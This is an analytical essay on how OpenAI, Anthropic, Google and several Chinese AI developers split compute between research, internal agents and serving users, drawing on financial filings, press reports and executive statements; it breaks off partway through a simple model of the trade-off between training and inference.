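Developers' own staff also run agents, and at OpenAI their use has recently grown faster than any published measure of customer demand. In mid-August 2026 the median member of its research organisation used over $600 of tokens a day at API prices, and the 90th-percentile user over $7,000. By October the median had reached $2,400, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The median therefore doubled about once a month, which is close to the rate Edelman and Emberson estimated in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

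Researchers can use this much because they run several agents in parallel. Before June, agents in OpenAI's research organisation worked fewer hours in total than the people did. By mid-August, the agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday. *How agents are transforming work* reports that users at the 99th percentile among OpenAI's staff run over 60 hours of agent work a day.

Sam Altman said in June that OpenAI's heaviest user uses about 100 billion tokens a month (Axios 2026, *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user*). That is equivalent to running the 30-call coding task described earlier about 4,400 times a day.

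These tokens cost OpenAI less to produce than their API price. If about half the price is profit, as Epoch AI guesses, $2,400 of tokens costs $1,200 to produce, enough to rent 25 H100s for a day at $2 an hour each. A thousand researchers each using that many tokens a day would need 25,000 H100 equivalents, or 1.4% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025.

The true figure is probably much higher, because a few people account for a large share of the use. If use follows a lognormal distribution, as very uneven quantities often do, and is as uneven as the August figures imply, the average would be about six times the median, and a thousand researchers would need nearly 160,000 H100e, or 9% of the 2025 fleet. OpenAI has more chips now, but no fleet can keep up with monthly doubling for long. Starting from the lower estimate, agents would need the whole 2025 fleet in a little over six months if use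 kept doubling monthly and the compute per token stayed the same.

When chips are scarce, though, the API price may be the better measure of what internal use costs OpenAI, since the company might otherwise have sold the same tokens to a customer at that price. It loses almost no revenue by using its chips internally at night, when it has capacity to spare.

Researchers' agents count as research compute, so when they leave fewer chips for training, customers aren't the cause. Suppose research has 60 units of compute and its agents' use grows from 10 units to 20, which cuts training from 50 units to 40. Someone who saw only that inference was growing and training was shrinking could easily blame customers for a shift that happened entirely within research.

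There are good reasons to count these agents as part of research rather than a drain on it. Experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, though the company notes that it also had much more compute than in 2025. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's prospectus as putting AI that improves AI at the core of its business plan. Mink, a writer for the newsletter The Rundown AI, suggests that large inference budgets may give leading developers an advantage by letting them use agents in research at scale.

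But agents are useful to research only up to a point, because they can write code for an experiment in minutes, but the experiment also needs chips to run. OpenAI says compute may become a more important limit as agents remove other bottlenecks. In that case, adding agents would mostly leave more experiments waiting for chips, and the agents would use some of those chips themselves. A developer would do better to give that compute to experiments.

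A lab's own agents also compete with customers more directly than pretraining does, since they can run on the same serving chips. In September OpenAI stopped selling its $200-a-month plan for nearly three weeks, while its median researcher was using more than $600 of tokens a day. OpenAI evidently put its researchers ahead of some potential subscribers, though it may have cut back other research to serve its users.

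## How developers divide their compute between research and serving

AI developers rarely publish how they divide their compute, so analysts mostly infer it from financial data. They start with what a company spent on chips, use leaked documents, stock-market filings or profit margins to estimate how much of that went to serving users, and count the rest as research. The best figures are for OpenAI and cover 2024 and 2025, including the year in which reasoning models and coding agents spread.

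### OpenAI in 2024

The 2024 figures come from documents that OpenAI showed to investors that September and that journalists later saw. They list $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. The research figure is amortised over "multiple years", meaning the cost is spread over several years' accounts, so OpenAI must have spent more than $1 billion on research compute that year. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years, which makes the year's spending $2 billion. It added this to the $3 billion for training, for a total of $5 billion, because outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates training from research.

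On these figures, research had 74% of OpenAI's compute, or 77% with a three-year spread. The documents also relied on forecasts for the last quarter of 2024. Epoch AI still thinks the totals are about right, because $1.8 billion of inference spending and $3.7 billion of revenue give a plausible margin of about 50%.

*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) cites a different press figure for that year, $2.4 billion for inference and hosting, which would lower research's share to 68%. The calculations below use 71%, the midpoint of 68% and 74%. Rounding the cost of serving to $2 billion also gives 71%.

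### OpenAI in 2025

Epoch AI puts OpenAI's cloud bill for 2025 at $16.3 billion and research's part of it at about half, or roughly $8 billion.

Sevilla and colleagues estimated OpenAI's research spending by subtracting the cost of inference from its total cloud bill. According to press reports, OpenAI had 33% of its revenue left after paying for inference. Its revenue was $13.1 billion, so inference cost about $8.8 billion, of which about $4.5 billion went to serving paying users and the rest to serving free users. If the whole cloud bill was $16.3 billion, $7.5 billion of it, or 46%, was left for research.

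OpenAI's audited accounts suggest a higher share for research. Zitron published figures from them in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, and the Financial Times also verified those figures. In 2025 OpenAI recorded $10.59 billion of payments to Microsoft as research and development and $6.05 billion as cost of revenue, the direct cost of providing its products. Zitron believes the research payments were most likely for training models. If both amounts paid for chips, research received 64% of that spending. The research payments to Microsoft alone are about $2.6 billion more than Epoch AI's estimate for all of OpenAI's research compute.

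Part of the disagreement may arise because OpenAI also rents chips from companies such as Oracle and CoreWeave, which its payments to Microsoft don't cover. If OpenAI used these other suppliers mainly to serve users, the Microsoft payments overstate the share of its compute that goes to research.

A bigger problem is that it's unclear where OpenAI records the cost of serving its free users. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, of whom only about 50 million paid, according to TechSpot. Sevilla and colleagues suspect that OpenAI counts the cost of serving the rest as marketing, because its marketing spending in early 2025 was too high to explain otherwise. The audited accounts partly fit this, since sales and marketing costs rose from $1.11 billion in 2024 to $5.73 billion in 2025. But only $527 million of the 2025 total went to Microsoft, far less than the roughly $4 billion it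 cost to serve free users. Either another supplier ran most of the free service, or OpenAI recorded much of its cost under another heading. If the research payments include some of that cost, 64% is too high for research's share.

The payments to Microsoft may also include money that wasn't for chips. Under a deal between the two companies, OpenAI gave Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, which would have been around $2.6 billion in 2025. Sevilla and colleagues note that accounting rules would normally make this part of the cost of revenue. In that case, only about $3.4 billion of the $6.05 billion went to serving, and research's share of the Microsoft chips was above 64%. The revenue share would also explain why OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, at $17.2 billion, were more than its entire reported cloud bill.

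Finally, Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, in products such as Copilot, and in 2025 it paid for the chips it used for this. They appear in neither OpenAI's accounts nor its cloud bill. Epoch AI thinks they could add as much as a quarter to OpenAI's fleet. Including them at that upper estimate would lower the research share from Epoch AI's 50% to 40%. But OpenAI could not have used these chips for research, so the calculations below leave them out.

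Research makes up 55% of the total when the audited research payments are added to the $8.8 billion estimate for serving. "Roughly half" is therefore a fair description of research's share in 2025, though judging by the accounts it may be a little low.

The accounts also show a smaller change from 2024 than the press figures do. Research and development made up 75% of combined spending on research and cost of revenue in 2024, and 72% in 2025. If marketing is added to the total, to include the cost of serving free users, the shares are 68% and 59%. These totals are a poor measure of compute because they include salaries and advertising, but they give a reason to doubt that research's share of compute fell by as much as 21 percentage points.

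### What the change meant in chips

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's fleet grew from about 386,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1,743,000 a year later. Multiplying these totals by the spending shares gives a rough estimate of how many chips went to research.

| H100e | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole fleet | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 4.5-fold |
| Research, at 71% and then 50% | 274,000 | 872,000 | 3.2-fold |
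| Serving, at 29% and then 50% | 112,000 | 872,000 | 7.8-fold |
| Research, had it kept 71% | 274,000 | 1,238,000 | 4.5-fold |

Of the 1.36 million H100e that OpenAI added during the year, 56% went to serving and 44% to research. Research compute more than tripled, but ended the year 30% lower than it would have been if research's share of the total had stayed constant. This 30% difference is not an estimate of how much serving crowded out research.

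The size of that shortfall depends heavily on which 2025 figures are right:

| Source of the 2025 share | Research share | Growth in research compute | Below a constant 71% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud bill minus Sevilla and colleagues' estimate for serving | 46% | 2.9-fold | 35% |
| Epoch AI | 50% | 3.2-fold | 30% |
| Audited research payments and Sevilla and colleagues' estimate for serving | 55% | 3.5-fold | 23% |
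| Audited payments to Microsoft | 64% | 4.1-fold | 10% |

So research compute roughly tripled or quadrupled in every case, while the shortfall could be anything from a tenth to a third.

The main weakness of this calculation is that it applies a full year's spending shares to the fleet at the end of that year. If research's share fell steadily through both years, it would have been about 60% at the end of 2024 and 40% at the end of 2025. Research compute would then have grown threefold and ended about 35% lower than if its share had stayed constant.

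Using each year's average fleet also avoids the problem. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023. If the fleet grew at a steady rate within each year, it averaged about 214,000 H100e in 2024 and 900,000 in 2025. With research shares of 71% in 2024 and 50% in 2025, research compute again grew about threefold.

The fleet estimates are a more serious source of error. If OpenAI had an average of 214,000 H100e in 2024 and a cloud bill of $6.8 billion, it paid about $3.60 per H100e-hour. The same calculation for 2025 gives a more normal $2.07. H100s rented for a little over $2 an hour for much of 2024, so OpenAI may have had more chips that year than its power figures suggest. Older A100 chips, which give less computing power for the money, may also explain some of the gap.

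Epoch AI's alternative estimate, based on cloud spending, puts the fleet at 506,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and 1.64 million at the end of 2025. On those figures, research compute grew only 2.3-fold. In the power-based estimate, combining the largest plausible 2024 fleet with the smallest plausible 2025 fleet gives growth of 1.8-fold. The spending-based estimate has wider margins of error, so the same combination would mean almost no growth. That is unlikely, but it shows how much the result depends on two uncertain fleet sizes.

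In testimony, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put its compute spending for 2026 at $50 billion, about three times as much as in 2025. An even split would give research $25 billion. Research spending would fall below its 2025 level of about $8 billion only if its share dropped below 16%, or below 21% if the audited figure of $10.59 billion is the better baseline. Chip rents rose in 2026, so the same money may buy less compute, but rents would have to rise a great deal before research needed close to half the budget to match its 2025 compute.

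### Anthropic, Google and two Chinese developers

Epoch AI has also compiled spending on research compute and inference at Anthropic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. The table also includes the OpenAI figures.

| Developer and period | Research compute | Serving | Research share | Origin of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% | Investor documents seen by journalists |
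| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | 50% | Press reports |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% | Press reports of company projections |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% | Stock-market filing |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% | Stock-market filing |

The figures for the Chinese companies are the most reliable, because both had to publish detailed accounts when they went public. They are also the least like OpenAI's. Z.ai had only $27 million of revenue in that half-year, so it had few customers to serve. Both companies also release many of their models openly, so other companies can serve those models on their own chips.

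The Information reported that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models. Epoch AI calculated the $2.7 billion for serving from a reported gross margin of 40% on $4.5 billion of revenue. The projections dated from December 2025, so there was little time left for actual spending to diverge from them. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic pays for the chips that cloud companies use to sell its models, and these made up roughly 10% of its compute. Excluding them would raise research's share to about 67%.

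Research's share probably fell at Anthropic too. The company spent about $2.5 billion on cloud compute in 2024. *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"* (Parekh, 2026) repeats the prospectus's figure of $386 million for revenue that year. Even if serving cost twice what customers paid, research had about 70% of the compute. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's fleet grew from 209,000 H100e to 1.19 million during 2025. If research's share fell from 70–85% to 60%, research compute still grew four- to fivefold. Like the OpenAI calculation, this one is weakened by applying yearly shares to year-end fleets.

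Published reports on Anthropic's prospectus and its November amendment give 2026 compute expense as one combined item. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that amount for the first half of the year. Sacra reports $9.9 billion for the third quarter and notes that this covers more than serving customers.

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the amendment separates out spending on compute under short-term commitments. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on this in the third quarter, about half of its total compute spending. The category is based on the type of contract, and Anthropic could have used those chips for research, serving or both.

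Anthropic's gross margin of 40% in 2025 means that it spent 60 cents on inference for every dollar of revenue. By the second quarter of 2026, according to Parekh, it spent only 48 cents on all its compute, including research. Serving must therefore have become much cheaper relative to what customers paid, so the 60% figure from 2025 no longer applies.

The headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* may indicate how much cheaper. Companies calculate margins in several ways. If this one compares all of Anthropic's revenue with the cost of serving its customers, serving took 15 of those 48 cents, and research could have had about two thirds of the compute. If the margin covers only some products or leaves out free users, serving's share was larger. This evidence is thin, but it is consistent with research's share at Anthropic rising in 2026 while its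 customers were running into usage limits.

Google has described how its machine-learning compute is split between Google Cloud and the rest of the company, but this doesn't show how much goes to research and how much to serving. Its chief financial officer said that about half went to Cloud in 2025 and that just over half would in 2026. Cloud's share includes chips that Google rents to other companies, among them Anthropic, and chips that serve Gemini to businesses. The rest includes compute for DeepMind's research, the consumer Gemini app, search and advertising.

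Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind used about 46% of Google's working AI chips at the end of 2025, or 1.58 million H100e. From Alphabet's spending on shared AI research, it infers, with little confidence, that DeepMind had on the order of a million H100e for research, which would be 63% of its total. SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepMind's training uses roughly 40% of all Google's compute, which would be about 1.37 million H100e on Epoch AI's fleet estimate. That would leave only about 200,000 for serving Gemini across all of Google's products, so at least one of these estimates is probably wrong.

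### The claim that two thirds of AI compute is inference

Serving took between 40% and a little over half of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute in 2025. Commentators on AI often put inference higher, at about two thirds of all AI compute, but their figure covers every kind of inference on every AI chip in the world, and frontier developers use only a minority of those chips.

Analysts estimated in mid-2025 that 50 to 60% of Meta's GPUs ran or trained recommender systems, the models that choose which posts and advertisements people see. The company makes trillions of these recommendations a day. Google uses AI chips for advertising, translation and maps, and cloud companies rent chips to thousands of businesses that run models but never train a large one.

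Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and xAI add up to about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, out of roughly 15 million in the world. If these five developers used half of their chips to serve users, inference would have to use 78% of everyone else's compute to reach two thirds of the world total. That is quite possible, so the worldwide claim could be true even if frontier developers used half of their chips for research.

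The claim also counts the inference that developers do for themselves. If a developer split 100 units of compute evenly between serving and research, and used a third of its research compute to generate rollouts and run internal agents, about 67 units would go to inference, but customers would use only 50 of them. Treating all 67 as customer demand would overstate that demand by a third.

### How much of research goes into final training runs

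Denain and Wu estimated the small share of research compute that goes into final training runs by adding up the cost of training each released model and dividing the sum by total spending on research compute. Developers release a model some months after they pay to train it, so Denain and Wu matched each period of spending to the models released one quarter later.

| Developer | Period of spending | Research compute | Final training runs |
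|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's 22.6% share depends a good deal on one model, the video generator Hailuo 02, whose training compute is uncertain. Denain and Wu put the cost of training it between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, much closer to the other two. MiniMax's twelve-month total of $141 million is also slightly less than the $142 million that Epoch AI's spending table lists for the first nine months of 2025 alone. If the twelve-month total is too low, the 22.6% is too high.

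The share of OpenAI's research spending that went to final training runs depends on a guess about amortisation. If OpenAI spread the cost of its research compute over three years, total research spending was $6 billion and final runs took about 8% of it. GPT-4.5 accounted for most of the cost of the final runs. Its run cost about $390 million at the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges for the number of chips, the length of the run and the hourly rent.

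Denain and Wu considered whether these shares should differ between leaders and followers. A company at the frontier has to try many ideas that fail, while a follower can copy what worked and spend more of its compute on the final run. MiniMax, which Anthropic has accused of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on, fits this explanation. Z.ai doesn't, since its share is close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to settle the question, but nothing in the data suggests that a frontier developer puts most of its research compute into final runs.

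In 2024, OpenAI used about 7% of its compute for final training runs, about a quarter for serving, and about two thirds for experiments and other research. It could have doubled its serving compute by taking chips only from the experiments, which would have left them with 60% of their compute.

Final runs use chips less evenly over the year than a yearly average suggests. GPT-4.5 probably trained for three to five months on somewhere between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s. At the midpoint of that range, the run occupied nearly half of OpenAI's research chips while it lasted if the power-based fleet estimate is right, and about a quarter if OpenAI had as many chips as its cloud bill suggests. If demand had surged during those months, OpenAI would have had far fewer chips to take from experiments than the yearly figure of 9.6% implies.

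## What developers say they gave up, and for what

The fourth premise of the crowding-out argument is that when a developer's customers and researchers want the same chips in the same week, the customers get them. Yearly spending shares don show whether this happens, but executives have publicly described several such decisions. Because they often did so while raising money, explaining a shortage or answering a competitor, their accounts of particular events deserve more weight than general complaints about scarce compute.

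### Research chips moved to users

The clearest account comes from OpenAI, which added an image generator to ChatGPT in March 2025. Users made so many pictures that the company ran short of chips. In a video posted in late 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had met the demand by "sacrificing the future for the present", making "very painful decisions to take a bunch of compute from research".

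Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* treats the video as partly a defence of OpenAI's spending on data centres and partly an excuse for falling behind Google, whose Gemini 3 had just led Sam Altman to declare a "code red". Either motive would be a reason to exaggerate the harm to research, but hardly to invent a transfer that many employees would have known about. Weinbach (2025) also reported at the time, in *We Do Not Have Enough Compute* (April 2), that OpenAI had publicly said the surge would delay its coming products.

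Brockman didn't say how many chips moved. According to Weinbach, Altman was publicly asking for GPUs in blocks of 100,000, so this estimate assumes OpenAI took one such block from research. If OpenAI's fleet grew at a steady rate through 2025, it had about 560,000 H100e at the end of March, and research had between half and 71% of them. Losing 100,000 would have cut research compute by between a quarter and a little over a third. But at that growth rate OpenAI was adding another 100,000 about every six weeks, so it could have returned that much compute to research fairly soon.

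OpenAI also limited image generation during the same surge, so users as well as researchers got less than they wanted. The demand came from people making pictures, which has little to do with reasoning models or agents. The best-documented transfer of compute from research to users therefore shows that OpenAI is willing to make one, but not that agents have caused one.

Weinbach also reported, without citing a source, that xAI moved GPUs from training to serving that spring, after its Grok 3 model became popular in India. He believed that about 12,000 of xAI's more than 200,000 Hopper GPUs were dedicated to serving, so even doubling that would have taken only about 6% of the fleet from training. He said Google gave its new Gemini 2.5 Pro more TPUs, but he didn't say they came from training. They could have come from older Gemini models, or from services such as YouTube that use the same chips.

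An earlier dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to tell where a research team's lost compute went. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI never delivered the 20% of compute it had promised to its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, wrote after resigning that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled for compute.

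Five people familiar with the team supported Leike's account. They said the problem worsened after the board's conflict with Altman in November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, voted to fire him. OpenAI also stopped selling ChatGPT Plus that month because it lacked capacity. The chips may equally have gone to users or to research teams with more influence.

### Alibaba's delivery demands

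The most direct statement that serving customers leaves little compute for research came from Lin Junyang (Justin Lin), the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, at a summit in Beijing in January 2026. Comparing his team with American developers, Lin said OpenAI and others put a huge amount of their compute into next-generation research, whereas for his team "just fulfilling delivery requirements already consumes the vast majority of our compute". That translation is from ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). Business Today (2026) quotes the slightly milder "most of our resources".

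Lin also estimated that the US had 10 to 100 times as much compute as China. That difference probably matters more than how each company divides its chips. Suppose Qwen had 10 units of compute and used 80% for serving, while an American rival had 100 units and used half for serving. The rival would have 50 units left for research and Qwen would have two, a 25-fold difference. If Qwen also used half of its compute for research, the rival would still have ten times as much.

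"Delivery" may also include more than answering customers' requests. Lin told the summit that phone makers had asked Qwen for a model with three to four billion parameters, between two sizes it already made, and that Alibaba's cloud customers needed various other models. If Lin counted training these models as delivery, some of that compute went to training, though not to frontier training.

Lin had a reason to stress the shortage, since it helped explain why Chinese models trailed American ones. Still, Alibaba's case fits the definition of crowding out better than OpenAI's does. US export controls restrict the advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy, so Alibaba can't easily turn extra revenue into extra chips. With fewer customers, Alibaba would probably have had nearly as many chips and more of them free for research, while OpenAI might have had far fewer chips.

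### Sora closed while Codex grew

On March 24, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, a video-generation app that had gone viral after launching the previous September. A spokesperson mentioned growing compute demand, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026). A week earlier, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, had told employees that the company was pausing "side quests" to focus on coding and business, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026).

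In August, Altman said Sora was a good product that could have become a decent business, but that it used too much compute and Codex had priority, Leiphone reports. OpenAI moved chips and staff to Codex. In April, an OpenAI executive had said that Codex's weekly users had grown from two million to three million in just under a month, Kim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*.

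Leiphone offers its own technical reason for the choice. A video model divides a clip into small patches. Doubling the clip's length, height and width produces eight times as many patches and up to 64 times as much computation in attention, which relates every patch to every other.

The model then revises the whole clip many times. Each pass changes most of what the previous one calculated, so the chips can't reuse stored results the way they do for text. A coding agent also needs a lot of compute, but it pauses whenever it runs a test, and the chips can serve other users in the meantime. An hour of an agent's work may take much less than an hour of chip time.

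OpenAI also had financial reasons to close Sora. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company wanted to put the resources into more profitable work, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. Axios described Sora as unprofitable and connected the closure to a possible stock-market listing. Altman's later remark that Sora "would have been super successful", quoted in Podcast Alpha's *Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Undershot Compute* (2026), makes the sacrifice sound larger than closing an app that lost money.

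Podcast Alpha compares the decision to OpenAI's ending of its robotics work after GPT-3. OpenAI had few users to serve before ChatGPT, so the company also drops projects simply to concentrate on others. If a shortage of chips for serving users was the urgent problem in March, the closure was a slow way to relieve it, because the app ran until April 26 and OpenAI planned to keep the API open until September 24.

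Research may even have gained from Sora's closure. In April, Brockman told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that Sora was "a different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT models, and that OpenAI would find it very hard to pursue both with limited compute (Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*). OpenAI kept image generation because its image models share the GPT architecture. Without a video product, OpenAI no longer had to train successors for it, though the Sora team continued its research for use in robotics. The closure therefore shows that OpenAI moved compute from one product to another, but not that it reduced compute for training as a whole.

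### OpenAI's order of priority

Altman's list of priorities from August 2025 is mostly about competition between products too. GPT-5 had just increased demand, and Altman posted the order in which OpenAI would meet it, as The Stack reported:

1. Paying ChatGPT users would get more total usage than before GPT-5.
2. API customers would get the capacity OpenAI had already allocated and promised, enough for about 30% growth.
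3. Free ChatGPT users would get better service.
4. New API demand beyond that would come last.

Research isn't on the list. OpenAI may have set the research allocation separately and left it unchanged, or Altman may have been writing for customers, who wanted to know their place in the queue. He added that the fleet would roughly double within five months. If research kept its share, its compute would also roughly double, even while new API customers waited.

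By April 2026 Brockman was saying that OpenAI didn't have enough compute even for its top two applications, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems. He told Kantrowitz that the "pain" of allocating compute was increasing. That pain could include conflicts between research and products, but all his examples were products.

His audience matters because OpenAI was presenting its compute as an advantage over Anthropic. In a memo to investors that month, which Kim reviewed, OpenAI said it had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and put Anthropic at 1.4. It wrote that "Compute is now a product constraint" and accused Anthropic of making customers bear the consequences of its short-sightedness. In June, Brockman said there would never be enough compute in the world to meet demand, according to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*. Investors who believe this will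 worry less about OpenAI building too much. OpenAI had raised $122 billion earlier in the year, much of it for infrastructure.

### Users who came second

DeepSeek appears to have put research first. Gelonghui published what it describes as a transcript of a private meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors. Neither Liang nor the company has confirmed it. In the transcript, Liang calls consumer users and business revenue by-products of the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can. He says that when DeepSeek suddenly became popular in early 2025, it tried to serve its new users well but made no effort to compete for more, and at one point didn't want to maintain the service.

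DeepSeek's pause on new API payments that February is consistent with this, since a company that prioritized customers might have taken more chips from research. But DeepSeek may have had few suitable chips to take.

Liang told the investors that demand, not compute, would ultimately limit revenue from businesses. He also said he set a high price for one model because he feared too much demand, then cut it to a quarter of that price. A company short of chips to serve its models would be unlikely to make that cut. Founders who are raising money usually exaggerate demand, so this part of the transcript is more believable than his praise for his company's restraint.

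DeepSeek was nevertheless short of compute for training. Liang put its fleet at about 20,000 H-series equivalents and said that training a model as large as the biggest American ones would take 50,000 GB300 chips. That many GB300s have at least six times the computing power of DeepSeek's whole fleet, so DeepSeek couldn't have trained such a model even if it had stopped serving users.

OpenAI also let some potential subscribers wait in September 2026 while its own researchers ran agents in large numbers. Developers therefore don't always favour users, though Alibaba did, as did OpenAI during the image surge.

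### Amodei's account of how demand sets the split

Dario Amodei has given the fullest explanation of why serving users might take compute away from training. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, he said a developer decides a year or two ahead how much compute to buy. It sets a target for dividing that compute between training and serving, but demand determines the actual split. If demand is higher than expected, "research gets squeezed".

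He illustrated this with invented numbers for the industry, which he said did not describe Anthropic. In his example, a developer pays $100 billion a year for compute and uses half of it to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, leaving a profit of $50 billion. The other two rows below apply the same ratio, $3 of revenue for each $1 of compute used for serving, to weaker and stronger demand.

| Demand | Serving | Research | Revenue | Profit or loss |
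|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker than expected | $30 billion | $70 billion | $90 billion | −$10 billion |
| As expected | $50 billion | $50 billion | $150 billion | $50 billion |
| Stronger than expected | $70 billion | $30 billion | $210 billion | $110 billion |

Developers have a clear incentive to favour users, because each billion dollars of compute moved from research to serving brings in $3 billion, as long as customers are waiting to buy. The developer in the last row makes more than twice the expected profit but has 40% less research compute.

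Amodei also argued that research has diminishing returns, because results improve roughly with the logarithm of the compute used. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that a company expecting rapid progress should spend more than half on research and accept lower profits. Amodei replied that going from 50% to 70% would increase research only 1.4 times, and that the extra $20 billion might be better spent serving customers or hiring engineers.

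The same logarithm is also a reason to avoid deep cuts. Cutting spending from $50 billion to $30 billion loses about one and a half times as much as raising it from $50 billion to $70 billion gains, and each further cut of the same size loses more than the last. A developer that wants to stay competitive will therefore stop moving chips to users at some point and ration use instead. Amodei accepts such a limit, since he says a company that only served its current models would fall behind and lose its customers.

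Anthropic's behaviour in the following months only partly fits his account. Its compute costs fell relative to its revenue, as he predicted for a company that had underestimated demand. But it rationed its subscribers at peak hours instead of serving all of them at the expense of research, and research may have kept about two thirds of its compute. If so, Anthropic's margins improved without squeezing research.

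Amodei also had a motive for giving this account, because he was defending Anthropic's caution in buying compute. Patel had asked why he was buying so cautiously if he expected enormously powerful AI within a few years. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026 and had been growing tenfold a year. At that rate, it would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Amodei said that if Anthropic bought $1 trillion of compute a year on that assumption and revenue came to $800 billion, it would go bankrupt. He preferred to plan for hundreds of billions.

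In July 2026 Altman expressed regret about a similar choice, saying OpenAI had "badly undershot" on compute because he "got psyched out by the financial markets", according to Podcast Alpha. This seems inconsistent with the memo that had praised OpenAI's foresight three months earlier, although OpenAI may have bought more compute than its rival and still too little. If Altman is right, OpenAI could have ordered more chips a year or two earlier and reduced the shortage that left researchers and users competing for compute.

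Expected demand can also affect a model's size before training starts. Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI used to concentrate on pretraining but had learned over the previous two years to consider the cost of running a model as well. As a result, "you don't necessarily go as big as you possibly could". The model has to be cheap enough to generate rollouts for reinforcement learning and to serve to customers. Limiting the number of weights is a concession to users that doesn't require moving chips from training to serving. It doesn't necessarily make the training run smaller either, because OpenAI can train a smaller model on more text.

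## Whether demand from users pays for more training compute than it takes

A developer can use less compute for each answer, and it can rent more chips with customers' payments. If compute per answer and the developer's total compute were both fixed, as the crowding-out argument assumes, every additional user would leave less for training.

### Dividing a fixed total

Epoch AI's analysis of the training-inference trade-off begins with the coincidence that a year of OpenAI's inference took about as much compute as training one model. Sam Altman had said that OpenAI was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Developers at the time trained their models on roughly 10 trillion tokens, and a token takes about three times as much compute in training as in inference, so training a model took as much compute as generating roughly 30 trillion tokens.

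The trade-off between training and inference compute may explain this. Suppose a developer uses 1 zettaFLOP (10^21 operations) for training and 100 for inference, and each tenfold increase in training compute cuts the inference compute needed to give users the same quality tenfold. Using 10 for training and 10 for inference would reduce the total from 101 to 20. Using 100 for training and 1 for inference would bring the total back to 101.

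The general rule, that training should get a fraction α/(α + β) of compute, has a short proof. If a developer moves a distance t along the trade-off, training compute T becomes 10^(−βt)T and inference compute I becomes 10^(αt)I, while performance stays the same. At the cheapest point, a very small move in either direction saves nothing. Setting the derivative of the total to zero at t = 0 gives

αI = βT

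For example, suppose a developer has a budget of 300 zettaFLOP, with α = 2 and β = 1. If it splits the budget evenly, with 150 for training and 150 for inference, it can raise training by 0.1 orders of magnitude and cut inference by 0.2, which reduces the total to 283. If it starts from the recommended split of 200 for training and 100 for inference, the same change raises the total to 315.

Epoch AI concludes that spending on training and inference should be roughly equal, or at least within a factor of ten of each other. It relies on a 2023 survey by Villalobos and Atkinson, who estimated how far several techniques can trade one kind of compute for the other. The last column below shows what Epoch AI's formula gives for their estimates, assuming each trade-off is constant over its range.

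| Technique | Range in training compute (orders of magnitude) | Range in inference compute (orders of magnitude) | Best share for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more text | 1.2 | 0.7 | 37% |
| Removing less useful weights | about 1 | about 1 | 50% |
| Searching many moves ahead in games | 1.6 | 1.6 | 50% |
| Sampling many answers, costly to check | 1 | 1.45 | 59% |
| Sampling many answers, cheap to check | 3 | 6 | 67% |

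OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving in 2025. That fits this prediction only loosely, because most research compute goes to experiments, which the analysis excludes.

### What happens when requests multiply

Epoch AI's analysis finds the way to reach a given quality with the least compute. The crowding-out argument instead concerns a developer with a fixed amount of compute and a growing number of requests. A model far simpler than any real developer's problem shows what that developer should do if it cares only about quality.

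Let T be training compute, i the compute spent on each request, D the number of requests and C the total. Suppose quality depends on

log T + s log i

The number s measures how much compute per request matters compared with training. Spending 1% more on every request improves quality as much as spending s% more on training. The budget is T + D·i = C, so i = (C − T)/D, and quality becomes

log T + s log(C − T) − s log D

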